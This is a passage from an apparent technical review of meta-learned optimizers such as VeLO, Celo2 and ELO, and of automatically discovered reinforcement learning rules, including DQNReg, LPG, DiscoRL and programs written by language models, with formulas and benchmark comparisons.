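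The usual remedy was to cut the run into short segments and backpropagate through one segment at a time. Andrychowicz and colleagues used this method in 2016 to train an LSTM (a network with a memory) as an optimizer. According to Huang and colleagues, it reached a lower loss than stochastic gradient descent or Adam on small problems. But this method biases the gradient because it ignores how a step in one segment affects later ones. For example, lowering the learning rate often reduces a noisy loss immediately, even when a higher rate would give a better final result. Zheng and colleagues note that this bias makes the resulting optimizers worse on unfamiliar tasks.

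### Estimating the gradient from forward runs

Evolution strategies avoid backpropagation through the run altogether. The outer loop adds a random vector $\epsilon$ to $\phi$, trains a model with the result, trains another with $\epsilon$ subtracted instead, and compares the two scores. With $n$ such pairs, and $\sigma$ for the typical size of the random numbers, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i\,\big(J(\phi+\epsilon_i) - J(\phi-\epsilon_i)\big).$$

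Suppose $\phi$ is a single number, $J = \phi^2$, $\phi = 3$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. If the random number is 0.1, the two scores are $3.1^2 = 9.61$ and $2.9^2 = 8.41$, and the estimate is $0.1 \times 1.2 / 0.02 = 6$, which is the exact derivative. Other random numbers give higher or lower estimates, which average to 6.

Despite the name, the method resembles gradient descent more than the evolutionary searches behind AutoML-Zero and Lion, because it keeps one candidate and moves it downhill. It estimates the gradient of $J$ averaged over the neighborhood of $\phi$, and the averaging smooths out the near-jumps. Many chips can share the work, since each needs only to run its own training and report a score. But every update of $\phi$ takes many complete training runs, and scoring short segments instead brings back the bias.

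Persistent evolution strategies (PES), which Vicol and colleagues introduced, remove that bias. Each of $N$ perturbed copies of the optimizer trains its own model and carries it over from one segment to the next. At the start of every segment, the copy receives a fresh random vector. At the end, PES multiplies the segment's loss by the sum of all the random vectors that this copy has received since its run began:

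$$\hat g_k = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_k^{(i)} L_k^{(i)}, \qquad \xi_k^{(i)} = \epsilon_1^{(i)} + \dots + \epsilon_k^{(i)}.$$

PES needs the sum because the loss in the third segment also depends on what the copy did in the first two. Multiplying by $\epsilon_3$ alone would miss the delayed effects of earlier steps. Vicol and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased for the blurred objective. One error remains in practice because the outer loop changes $\phi$ during the run, so each model's state partly reflects older versions of $\phi$. Small outer-loop steps limit this error. With segments of 50 steps, a run of 2,000 steps yields 40 updates instead of one.

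### VeLO and its limits

Metz and colleagues did not use PES for VeLO. They used plain evolution strategies on complete runs, which is far less efficient, partly because this made it simple to target the final loss. The tasks also required more compute than those of later projects. A program generated them at random from families such as image classifiers, small language models and the training of other learned optimizers. Training ran on 1,000 to 4,000 chips for about four weeks. After 17 days, the researchers saw signs of meta-overfitting and switched to larger tasks. They also changed other settings by hand during training, and had enough compute for only one full-scale run.

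VeLO has two levels. A large LSTM runs once for each weight matrix, takes the training loss and the fraction of the run completed as input, and sets the weights of a tiny network. That network computes the step for each weight in the matrix. This design gives VeLO much more capacity with little extra computation per weight.

Without any tuning, VeLO beat all 15 standard optimizers on a set of 83 small benchmark tasks, even though their learning rates were tuned for each task. On more than 85% of the tasks, it also beat the best of 1,000 settings of an Adam variant. VeLO learned during meta-training to take small steps at the start and end of a run, and to use step sizes that differed by up to a factor of a million between matrices. Meta-training rewarded only the final loss, so the loss sometimes stalled or rose in the middle of a run and dropped sharply just before the end. Users therefore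 have to specify the length of the run in advance.

The advantage disappeared on large models. VeLO fell behind carefully tuned Adam on an image model with 650 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned Adafactor, even with batches four times as large. Metz and colleagues put the limit at about 500 million weights, and Moudgil and colleagues put it at about 600 million. Few of the meta-training tasks used models even 5% as large as the lower estimate. VeLO also got worse on runs of more than 200,000 steps. Its meta-training did not include reinforcement learning, and it did poorly on those tasks, with a simulated four-legged robot in one test learning only to stand still.

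An independent evaluation, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), was more critical. It found that VeLO was sensitive to the number of steps the user specified, did not consistently find better solutions than competing optimizers, and did not lower the training loss faster. If users have to tune the step count for each problem, VeLO loses much of its main appeal, which is avoiding tuning.

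### Celo2

In 2025, Moudgil and others trained an optimizer called Celo in 24 GPU-hours. Celo learned both the direction of each step and a schedule of step sizes, but it did not generalize to large models. For Celo2, Moudgil and others trained only the update rule and left the step size and its schedule to the user.

The inner loop trained tiny image classifiers on four data sets: handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and small photographs, all reduced to 8 by 8 pixels. Each run lasted 100 to 2,000 steps, and PES updated the optimizer every 50 steps. The researchers also multiplied each classifier's starting weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000, so that the optimizer would be trained on gradients of very different sizes.

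When Celo2 trains a new model, it updates each weight matrix as follows:

1. The small network proposes a step for every weight in the matrix.
2. Muon's orthogonalization evens out the resulting matrix of steps.
3. A normalization divides the steps by their typical size, so that only their relative sizes matter.
4. The optimizer multiplies them by the user's learning rate and adds weight decay in the same way as AdamW.

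In the language models, AdamW updates the embeddings (the weights that turn tokens into vectors) and the weights that don't form a matrix.

The largest test was a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the meta-training tasks. Celo2 trained it stably and reached a lower loss than AdamW or VeLO. Celo2 also trained an ImageNet classifier for 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than any run in meta-training, and matched VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. On three Atari games, it did about as well as tuned AdamW, while VeLO stalled early. Celo2 generalized well to these tasks, though none resembled the small-image tasks used in meta-training.

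Moudgil and colleagues also compared Celo2 with Muon on a language model with 124 million weights. In one version, the only difference was that Muon orthogonalized the momentum, while Celo2 orthogonalized the small network's output. Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run, but it finished at 3.3559 to Muon's 3.3564, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With its default scaling, Celo2 finished slightly behind Muon, at 3.3679. So at this size, Celo2's advantage over AdamW probably comes more from orthogonalization than from anything the small network learned.

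Celo2 uses more memory than AdamW because it stores four running averages per weight instead of two, and the orthogonalization made training take about 1.3 times as long.

### Learning by imitation

In July 2026 Huang and colleagues published ELO, a method for meta-training existing designs such as Celo2. They observed that an optimizer soon learns to handle the first steps of a run, while most failures happen later, so restarting every run from random weights wastes computation on steps the optimizer already handles well. ELO saves the lowest-loss state from each run and starts 80% of new runs from a saved state. Resumed runs can also be saved and resumed, so training can reach steps in the tens of thousands even though each run lasts at most 2,000 steps.

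On its own, this made meta-training unstable, because the optimizer was trained on late stages before it could handle early ones. ELO therefore adds a human-designed optimizer as a teacher. At first, the model follows only the teacher's steps, and the learned optimizer is scored on how closely its proposed steps match them in direction and length. The model's steps then shift gradually towards the learned optimizer's own, and the score shifts towards the task loss. By the end, only the task loss counts, so the learned optimizer can surpass its teacher. The best teacher was Muon for Celo2 and AdamW for a simpler design without orthogonalization.

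Training Celo2 in this way took 6 hours and 25 minutes on one H100, a powerful GPU. Celo2 beat AdamW on every task. It also beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but lost to Muon at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to other model sizes less well than strong human-designed ones.

ELO helped the simpler design most. An ImageNet classifier trained with that design reached 75.2% accuracy, up from 32.1% without ELO, compared with 74.0% for AdamW and 75.9% for the original Celo2. A plain network with no orthogonalization can beat AdamW on this task, but the version that did so was trained with AdamW as its teacher.

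Adoption has been slow. VeLO's software requires JAX, a less common alternative to PyTorch. *Pylo* introduces a PyTorch library meant to make learned optimizers accessible to the roughly 80% of the field that doesn't use JAX.

### What people supplied

VeLO and Celo2 divide the work differently between people and meta-training:

| Part of the rule | VeLO | Celo2 |
|---|---|---|
| Running averages of gradients | Human design | Human design |
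| Turning features into a step for each weight | Learned | Learned |
| Relative step size of each matrix | Learned | Fixed by normalization |
| Overall step size | Learned | Tuned by the user |
| Schedule over the run | Learned | Chosen by the user |
| Evening out each matrix of steps | None | Muon's orthogonalization |
| Embeddings and biases | Learned | AdamW in language models |

Moudgil and colleagues measured how several design choices affected the loss of a language model with 30 million weights, using a version of Celo2 without orthogonalization. The loss was 3.812 with all of the choices. It rose to 3.961 without normalization and to 4.417 without random scaling of the starting weights. Applying normalization only after meta-training did not help, which suggests that the small network has to learn with it.

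These choices make it easier to learn an optimizer from small tasks. The right step size and schedule depend heavily on the size of the model, so an optimizer that learns them from tiny classifiers can easily learn the wrong ones. In Celo2's tests, the best learning rate fell from 0.00046 for the model with 30 million weights to 0.00002 for the one with 1.3 billion. Moudgil and colleagues removed the part of the rule that was hardest to transfer by leaving the learning rate to the user. The user has to find it by trial, as with AdamW, and on a large model a single trial can use far more compute than Celo2's entire meta-training.

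The 4.5 hours also cover only the final meta-training run. The researchers had chosen the network's size and one of its decay rates by comparing finished optimizers on the language model with 30 million weights. This was in effect a further search, done by hand around the outer loop with a larger proxy task. The result at 1.3 billion weights is still good evidence of meta-generalization, but language modeling had already influenced the optimizer's design.

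The rest of the saving came from PES and tiny tasks. In Huang and colleagues' version, the inner loop trained networks with a single hidden layer of 32 units, so small that moving data took longer than the arithmetic.

### The description length of a learned optimizer

Celo2's network leaves out the 11 features for the step number, which leaves 28. Its number of weights, including one offset per unit, is therefore

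$$(28+1)\times 8 + (8+1)\times 8 + (8+1)\times 1 = 313.$$

At 16 bits per weight, Celo2's network takes about 5,000 bits. By the count used earlier, Lion's six statements take about 80 bits before constants, so Celo2's network is roughly 60 times as long, not counting the code for its features and orthogonalization. VeLO is far larger. An LSTM with 512 units and 512 inputs has about 2.1 million weights, or 34 million bits, and VeLO has other parts too.

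Celo2 probably contains less than 5,000 bits of information, because many slightly different sets of weights should work equally well. A network with half as many units per layer did clearly worse, with a loss of 4.128 instead of 3.812. Networks with two and four times as many units also did slightly worse.

Celo2 is a longer rule than Lion, but finding it took much less compute. The search for Lion used about 72,000 chip-hours, roughly 16,000 times as many as Celo2's meta-training. The chips differ, and Lion's proxy tasks were much larger, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Even so, it shows that a rule's description length is a poor predictor of how much compute the search will take. Meta-training can use an estimated gradient to improve all 313 of Celo2's numbers at once. Celo2's search was also narrower than its bit count suggests, because people had already fixed the form of the rule.

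### From networks to formulas

If a learned optimizer is easier to find than a formula, it may pay to train the network first and distil it into a formula afterwards, as Zheng and colleagues did. Their formula described earlier, which imitates an LSTM optimizer of the 2016 type, is

$$\Delta\theta_t = 0.013\,e^{-0.835\,\mathrm{asinh}(t)}\left(\mathrm{erfc}\Big(\sinh(g_t) + \sum_{i=0}^{19} c_i \tanh(g_{t-i})\Big) - 1\right).$$

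The function $\mathrm{erfc}(s) - 1$ falls smoothly from 1 to −1 as $s$ increases. The weight therefore moves down by nearly the full step size when recent gradients are strongly positive, and up by the same amount when they are strongly negative. This is a softened version of the sign update. The factor in front shrinks the step to about 1/80 of its initial size after 100 steps and to about 1/4,000 after 10,000.

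The formula has 22 constants, which take 352 bits at 16 bits each, and its functions add less than 100 bits. This makes it about a tenth as long as Celo2's network. Most of its length is the 20 coefficients for past gradients, though an ordinary running average does a similar job with one constant.

Zheng and colleagues report that such formulas work almost as well as the original network. They mainly lose flexibility. An LSTM can use information from any earlier step, while the formula uses only the last 20 gradients. The formula's schedule is also fixed, so one taken from short runs may take steps that are much too small late in a long run.

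Because the formula needs little memory, Zheng and colleagues could train it further on larger tasks. They made its constants adjustable again and meta-trained it directly on an image classifier with 23.5 million weights. The resulting rule beat tuned human-designed optimizers on a classifier with 58 million weights and on a different type of network.

Other researchers have analyzed learned optimizers without converting them into formulas. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) reports that they found the optimizers had learned momentum, gradient clipping, learning rate schedules and automatic adjustment of the learning rate, all of which people had already invented. Both kinds of analysis predate Celo2. Its 313 weights may be few enough for a similar study of how its output differs from ordinary momentum.

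## Can machines discover rules for learning from reward?

Lion, VeLO and Celo2 all use the gradient of a loss that people have chosen. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards by trial and error, without a list of correct answers from which to compute a loss. A learning rule here also has to turn rewards into targets for the network. Since 2020, searches have found such rules, some of them short formulas and others large neural networks. DiscoRL, a neural network that Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind presented in *Nature*, scored higher on Atari games than the human-designed rules published before it.

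### Learning from successive predictions

The learning system, or agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. A value function predicts how much reward will follow, usually discounting later rewards by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. The agent can improve these predictions before an episode ends by comparing each one with the next.

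Q-learning, a classic method, keeps an estimate $Q(s_t,a_t)$ of the value of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), slightly simplified, an agent that receives reward $r$ and reaches state $s_{t+1}$ makes the update

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\big[Y - Q(s_t,a_t)\big], \qquad Y = r + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a).$$

Suppose the estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 8, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The target $Y$ is then 8.2, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate rises to 5.32. Using one learned estimate to improve an earlier one is called bootstrapping, and *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes it as a central idea of the field.

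DQN, a human-designed method known for its results on Atari games, replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. In its simplest form, it minimizes $\delta^2$, where $\delta = Q(s_t,a_t) - Y$. An older copy of the network computes the target $Y$, so the target doesn't shift with every update.

### Evolving a better loss

*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) searched for a loss function to replace DQN's. Each candidate was a program of up to 20 operations that computed a loss from one step of experience, and gradient descent trained an agent on that loss. The search used regularized evolution and duplicate detection, as AutoML-Zero did, and evaluated about 20,000 programs in three days on 300 processors.

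The search rediscovered DQN's loss exactly when it started from random programs and used pole balancing and a simulated moon landing as tasks. With pole balancing alone, it found the same formula without the discount factor. As in AutoML-Zero, the choice of tasks determined which parts of the rule evolved.

A warm start from DQN's loss worked better, with a final score 40% higher on a set of five tasks. One such search produced a loss called DQNReg:

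$$L_{\text{DQNReg}} = \delta^2 + 0.1\,Q(s_t,a_t).$$

The added term pushes value estimates down. With the target held fixed, the derivative of the loss with respect to $Q$ is $2\delta + 0.1$, which is zero at $\delta = -0.05$, so the estimate settles 0.05 below its target. The target also contains an estimate that is too low, so the shortfalls add up over an episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total can reach $0.05/(1-0.99) = 5$. In the experiments, DQNReg's estimates stayed well below the true values.

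This can help because DQN tends to overestimate values. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is wrong by 1, up or down at random, the larger of the two estimates averages 0.5. DQN's target contains such a maximum, so it spreads the overestimate to earlier states. An agent that underestimates all its actions by a similar amount still ranks them correctly.

Another search produced DQNClipped, which lowers the estimates only under certain conditions:

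$$L_{\text{DQNClipped}} = \max\!\big[Q(s_t,a_t),\ \delta^2 + Y\big] + \max\!\big[\delta,\ \gamma\,\big(\max_a Q(s_{t+1},a)\big)^2\big].$$

For most of training, about 95% of the updates are the same as DQN's. The formula pushes the estimates down mainly at the start, when overestimation is worst.

Human researchers had been working on the same problem. Double DQN (2015) changes how the target is calculated, and conservative Q-learning (2020) adds a penalty on value estimates. That penalty lowers the values of all actions relative to the one in the data, whereas DQNReg lowers the value of the action taken. Co-Reyes and colleagues regard the evolved formulas as related to existing ideas.

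DQNReg matched or beat DQN and double DQN on nearly all of the small tasks. It also did well on four Atari games, although the search had used no tasks with images. On Road Runner it scored 65,516, compared with 44,127 for the best of three human-designed methods. But four games are a small sample, and the scores for the human-designed methods came from earlier papers.

DQNReg adds only two operations to DQN's loss. One multiplies by a tenth, a ready-made operation in the search language, and the other adds the result to the loss. Specifying the two operations and their inputs takes about 20 bits, similar to the part of Lion that was not already in AdamW. Finding them still took some luck, since four of ten repeated searches reached the highest score and only two of those four found DQNReg.

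### Predictions without an assigned meaning

Every formula in that search could use a value function. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh et al. (2020) asked whether a search could also discover what an agent should predict. Their agent produces a policy and a vector $y$ of 30 numbers that add up to 1, and they did not specify what those numbers should represent.

The learning rule, called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is an LSTM that reads 20 steps of experience in reverse order, so its output for each step can depend on what happened afterwards. At each step it receives the reward, a flag for the end of an episode, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and the vectors $y$ for the current and next states. It returns a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$, which change the agent's weights $\theta$ in the direction

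$$\Delta\theta \propto \hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) - \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big).$$

If $\hat\pi$ is positive, the first term makes the chosen action more likely. The second term moves $y$ towards $\hat y$, with $D_{\text{KL}}$ measuring the difference between the two distributions. LPG's inputs don't include the observations or which action the agent chose, so the same rule can train agents for entirely different games.

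The outer loop's problem is difficult because changing $y$ has no useful effect on behavior at first. The vector becomes useful only if LPG learns both to put information in it and to use that information when updating the policy. The outer loop backpropagates through five agent updates at a time. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) attributes such limits on the number of updates to memory constraints. These limits bring back the short-horizon bias that PES avoids for learned optimizers.

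Meta-training ran 960 agents in parallel on 15 toy environments, most of them small grids with objects to collect or chains of states in which the first action determines a reward much later. It took about 24 hours on 16 cores of Google's AI chips. On most of these environments, LPG then beat A2C, a standard human-designed method that learns a policy and a value function together. A version of LPG with an ordinary value function in place of $y$ did much worse, which suggests that learning what to predict was important.

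The predictions resembled value functions. A small network could recover the true values from $y$ almost as accurately as from a conventional value estimate. It could also recover values for stronger discounting, which a conventional estimate did not contain. LPG had therefore found a form of bootstrapping, with somewhat richer predictions than people usually use.

On Atari, LPG trained agents that outscored humans on 14 of 57 games, but it performed worse than A2C overall. Oh and colleagues had chosen the rule and its settings based on results from two of the Atari games, so the test was not completely blind. Adding more toy environments to meta-training improved the Atari results, and later work sought better environments. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) kept LPG's form and adjusted which grid worlds were used during meta-training,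 while DeepMind replaced the toy environments with full games.

### DiscoRL

In DiscoRL, agents produce the following outputs:

- a policy
- a prediction vector $y$ for each observation
- a prediction vector $z$ for each possible action
- an ordinary estimate of each action's value
- a prediction of the agent's own future policy

Only $y$ and $z$ have no assigned meaning. As in LPG, the learning rule is a network that reads a stretch of experience backwards. It takes in the agent's outputs, the rewards and the ends of episodes, and it puts out targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$. The agent then minimizes

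$$L = D(\hat\pi, \pi) + D(\hat y, y) + D(\hat z, z) + L_{\text{aux}},$$

where $D$ measures the difference between a target and the agent's output, and $L_{\text{aux}}$ trains the two outputs with fixed meanings. Unlike LPG, which only raises or lowers the probability of the chosen action, DiscoRL sets a target for the whole policy.

The network starts with random weights $\eta$, so at first it is a random learning rule. A population of agents uses it, each in its own environment, and the outer loop adjusts $\eta$ to increase their rewards $J$:

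$$\nabla_\eta J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_\eta \theta)\,(\nabla_\theta J)\big].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta J$ describes how an agent's reward would change with its weights, and $\nabla_\eta\theta$ describes how those weights would have differed under a slightly different rule. As in LPG, the program computes the second factor by backpropagating through a short window of agent updates. Each agent has a lifetime of between 20 million and 200 million steps, after which a new agent replaces it. The rule therefore has to work for both new and experienced agents.

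Oh and colleagues produced two versions. They discovered Disco57 using 128 agents playing 57 Atari games, and Disco103 using 206 agents playing those games, the 16 ProcGen games, whose levels are randomly generated, and the 30 three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips, and Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores. Disco103 therefore used about 123,000 core-hours, 320 times LPG's total, though LPG ran on an older type of chip. At two cores per chip, this is slightly less than the search for Lion used.

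The best version of Disco57 appeared after about 600 million steps per game, as much experience as three ordinary Atari experiments. The search also had to backpropagate through the agents' updates, which adds a great deal of computation that an ordinary experiment doesn't need.

### Results and what the predictions track

On Atari, Disco57 scored 13.86, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. This is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results so that a few games with huge scores can't dominate it. Disco57 beat MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans ahead with a learned model of the game, and also took less time to run. The outer loop had developed the rule on the same 57 games used in this test, though the agents in the test started from scratch.

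Environments that the outer loop never used are a better test. Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen and was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. In NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, it reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition without any rewards or subtasks designed for the game. This is much stronger meta-generalization than LPG showed.

Disco103 did about as well on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero's record on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The gains on ProcGen and DMLab-30 are unsurprising, since Disco103 had trained on them. The gains on Crafter and Sokoban are evidence that training on more varied environments produces a more general rule. But Disco103 also used nearly twice as much computation, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

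Oh and colleagues examined what the unassigned predictions represented. The predictions often spiked shortly before large rewards. They also contained information about the policy's future entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads probability over its actions. They depended on different parts of the image than the policy and the value estimate did. Altering the predictions for later states changed the targets for earlier ones, so DiscoRL, like LPG, had learned to bootstrap. The predictions seem to complement the value function, but nobody has yet found a clear meaning for each one.

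### Independent tests in 2026

DeepMind released its code and the weights of Disco103, which let other researchers test the rule. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, repeated the discovery procedure on a small scale. Untrained neural networks with random weights served as the games, and the run took about 616 GPU-hours. The resulting rule improved on its random starting point in all 26 games tested. On four generated games that it had not trained on, it covered 96% of the distance from random play to DQN. Six human-designed games were harder. The table gives the average score of five agents per rule (higher is better):

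| Game | Random rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN, a far older method, beat Disco103 on four of the six. The conditions were very different from DeepMind's. Gaspard's agents were small networks that read the Atari console's memory instead of the screen and trained for 4 million steps. The result shows that Disco103 isn't a reliable replacement for DQN on small problems, though it doesn't contradict the *Nature* scores. GREMLIN rests on a single discovery run, so it is unclear whether more meta-training would close the gap.

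Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, studied a second recurrent network inside Disco103 that keeps its memory throughout an agent's lifetime. In Catch, a simple game with a paddle and a falling ball, Disco103 learned well when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, it learned well only with factors from 1 to 1,000, so the memory helps the rule cope with small rewards.

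Another of Luo's experiments reversed the controls partway through training. Disco103 at first seemed to recover much better than DQN, but when Luo gave DQN a replay buffer (its store of past experience) of the same capacity as Disco103's, DQN recovered slightly better. Much of Disco103's apparent advantage came from how long each agent kept outdated data, rather than from a better learning rule. On a task with rare rewards, Disco103 could solve problems of about the same depth as DQN and A2C, so it doesn't seem to explore better than they do.

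DiscoRL's training environments each contained a single agent. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) applied Disco103 to tasks in which two agents learn together. In a cooking game, agents trained with MAPPO, a standard human-designed method for teams, scored 18.5 with their training partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners and obstructed them less often.

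The results were weaker on a navigation task. After short training, the team's score rose by 1.07, but the agent trained with Disco103 scored 0.12 lower than before when paired with the untrained version of its partner. The partner's learning had hidden this decline. With eight times as much training, Disco103 slightly overtook MAPPO. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) instead meta-trains a new rule for repeated two-player games. The rule uses only the agent's own experience and the payoff table.

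### Is the discovered rule compact?

LPG's description gives enough detail to count its weights. Its LSTM, with 256 units and six inputs, has $4 \times (6+256+1) \times 256 = 269{,}312$ weights, and the smaller layers around it bring the total to about 278,000, or 4.4 million bits at 16 bits per weight. DQNReg has about nine operations, or roughly 100 bits in its own search language. LPG is tens of thousands of times as long as DQNReg and nearly 900 times as long as Celo2's network.

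DiscoRL is presumably even longer. It uses the same kind of network, but with more inputs, prediction vectors of 600 numbers instead of 30, and the second recurrent network. As with Celo2, the rule may contain much less information than its size suggests, but nobody has reduced it to a short program.

People also designed much of what surrounds the network, including the agents, the form of the loss, the value estimate and the prediction of the future policy. A human-designed optimizer still turns the loss into weight changes by gradient descent. Luo describes further details of the value estimate, such as a formula that compresses large values before the agent learns to predict them. The outer loop needs its own reinforcement learning method to estimate how to increase the agents' rewards, and LPG used A2C. The *Paper Notes* list this human-made structure among DiscoRL's limitations, along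 with its cost and the lack of tests on continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints.

### Comparing ways to find such rules

A trained rule could in principle serve as the model for a shorter one. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, tested this along with several alternatives. They applied each method to several kinds of rule: LPG, a replacement for the part of PPO (a standard human-designed method) that discourages large changes of policy, and two learned optimizers for reinforcement learning. They did not evolve formulas directly, as Co-Reyes and colleagues had, because testing thousands of candidates in simulated environments costs too much. Their ratings were as follows:

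| Method | New experience needed | Speed of the finished rule | Readability | Handling of many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-train a neural network | High | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Train a network of the same size to imitate it | None | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Train a smaller network to imitate it | None | Medium | Bad | Good |
| Evolve a formula to imitate it | None | Fast | Medium | Bad |
| Have a language model propose programs | Low | Fast | Good | Medium |

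Imitation needs no new experience because the imitator learns from artificial inputs. An imitator the same size as the original network sometimes generalized better. For LPG, both sizes of imitator had higher average scores than the original on unfamiliar games, though the difference was clear only for the smaller one.

Formulas worked for the PPO replacement, which has few inputs, but failed for OPEN, a learned optimizer with 20 inputs. One of the resulting formulas changes every weight by about −0.0004 plus random noise, almost regardless of the gradient. Goldie and colleagues did not attempt a formula for LPG because 19 inputs at each of 20 steps would give 380 variables. The formula from Zheng and colleagues used only 20 gradients. These experiments did not support the Lion paper's suggestion that symbolic rules should generalize better than neural networks.

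The language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, needed only tens of candidates. Its version of the PPO replacement did worst on the training tasks and best on unfamiliar ones, probably because it stayed close to PPO. Its simple optimizer was the best that any method produced, helped by a learning rate the researchers had tuned for each task. It could not make good use of OPEN's extra inputs, and for LPG it had no known program to start from. Goldie and colleagues meta-trained each rule only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. o3-mini dates from January 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

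## What changes when a language model writes the candidate programs?

In the comparison by Goldie and colleagues, o3-mini wrote a good optimizer after tens of attempts, far fewer than AutoML-Zero or the search for Lion made. Those searches mutated programs at random, whereas a language model has been trained on much of the published work on learning algorithms. Since 2024, researchers have used language models to write losses, reinforcement learning rules and optimizers, and a few of the results beat strong human-designed rules.

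### One cycle of the search

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2024) and AlphaEvolve (2025) established the method. Like regularized evolution, they keep a collection of scored programs, and they repeat the following cycle:

1. The search software picks a parent from the programs with high scores, along with a few others as examples.
2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, the text that the language model reads, together with a description of the task.
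3. The language model writes a new program or an edit to the parent.
4. An evaluator runs the new program and scores it. A program that crashes or gives an invalid answer gets no score.
5. The software stores the new program if it is good enough, and weaker programs eventually drop out.

Suppose the parent program is AdamW and the score is the loss of a small network after a fixed number of steps. A random mutation might replace the division by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ with a sign function. Sign-based updates usually need a much lower learning rate, so the mutated program could score badly and be discarded before another mutation lowered the rate. A language model can make both changes in one edit because its training data covers sign-based methods. It can also use any operation the programming language allows, including matrix multiplication, which was not available in the search that found Lion.

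The best-known results of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are not learning rules, and they are hard to reproduce. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor et al., 2026) reports that FunSearch found its headline result, a mathematical construction called a cap set, in only 4 of 140 runs. AlphaEvolve sped up a piece of code for training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which makes training cheaper but doesn't change the learning rule. Outside researchers can't repeat AlphaEvolve's searches, which depend on Google's private infrastructure.

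### Losses and reinforcement learning rules

In 2024 Chris Lu and colleagues used GPT-4 to search for a loss that trains language models on human preferences, given as pairs of answers labeled with the one people preferred. GPT-4 wrote each candidate loss as code. The software then trained a model with that loss, scored the model's answers, and returned the score to GPT-4 before it generated the next candidate. After about 100 candidates, the search produced DiscoPOP, which blends two known losses, the logistic and the exponential, in proportions that depend on how strongly the model already favors the preferred answer. DiscoPOP also worked on tasks not used in the search.

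In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) searched for complete rules for learning from reward. Each candidate was a program that computed a loss from the agent's experience and could train additional networks. The policy network, the Adam optimizer and the training loop stayed the same. To steer the search away from textbook methods, the researchers forbade the language model to write programs that used bootstrapping or combined a policy with a value function.

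About two thirds of the new candidates came from rewriting one component of a parent, and the rest from combining two parents. When choosing a second parent, the search gave equal weight to its score and to how much its code differed from the first parent's. With this weighting, the best rules reached 0.65 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.50 or 0.56 when the search used only one of the two criteria.

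Each population produced 24 candidates per generation for ten generations, or 240 in total. Testing a candidate took 25 training runs, five on each of five tasks, so a complete search used about 1,200 GPU-hours. The choice of language model made a large difference. Searches with Claude 4.5 Opus reached only 0.37 to 0.47, so Sygkounas and colleagues kept just the two best rules from GPT-5.2. They then tuned the constants in these rules by random trials, within ranges a language model had suggested.

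Both rules learn a model of the environment and use it to plan a few steps ahead. CG-FPD trains the policy to imitate the resulting plans, while DF-CWP-CP improves the policy by following gradients through the simulated steps. The table compares the rules with the best of four human-designed methods on each task (higher is better). It omits two easy tasks on which both rules and the human-designed methods reached the maximum score.

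| Task | Used in the search | Best human-designed method | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Yes | 250 (DQN) | 241 | 261 |
| Mountain Car | Yes | −128 (PPO) | −106 | −109 |
| Acrobot | Yes | −62 (DQN) | −91 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 4,989 (SAC) | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Swimmer | No | 95 (PPO) | 248 | 220 |
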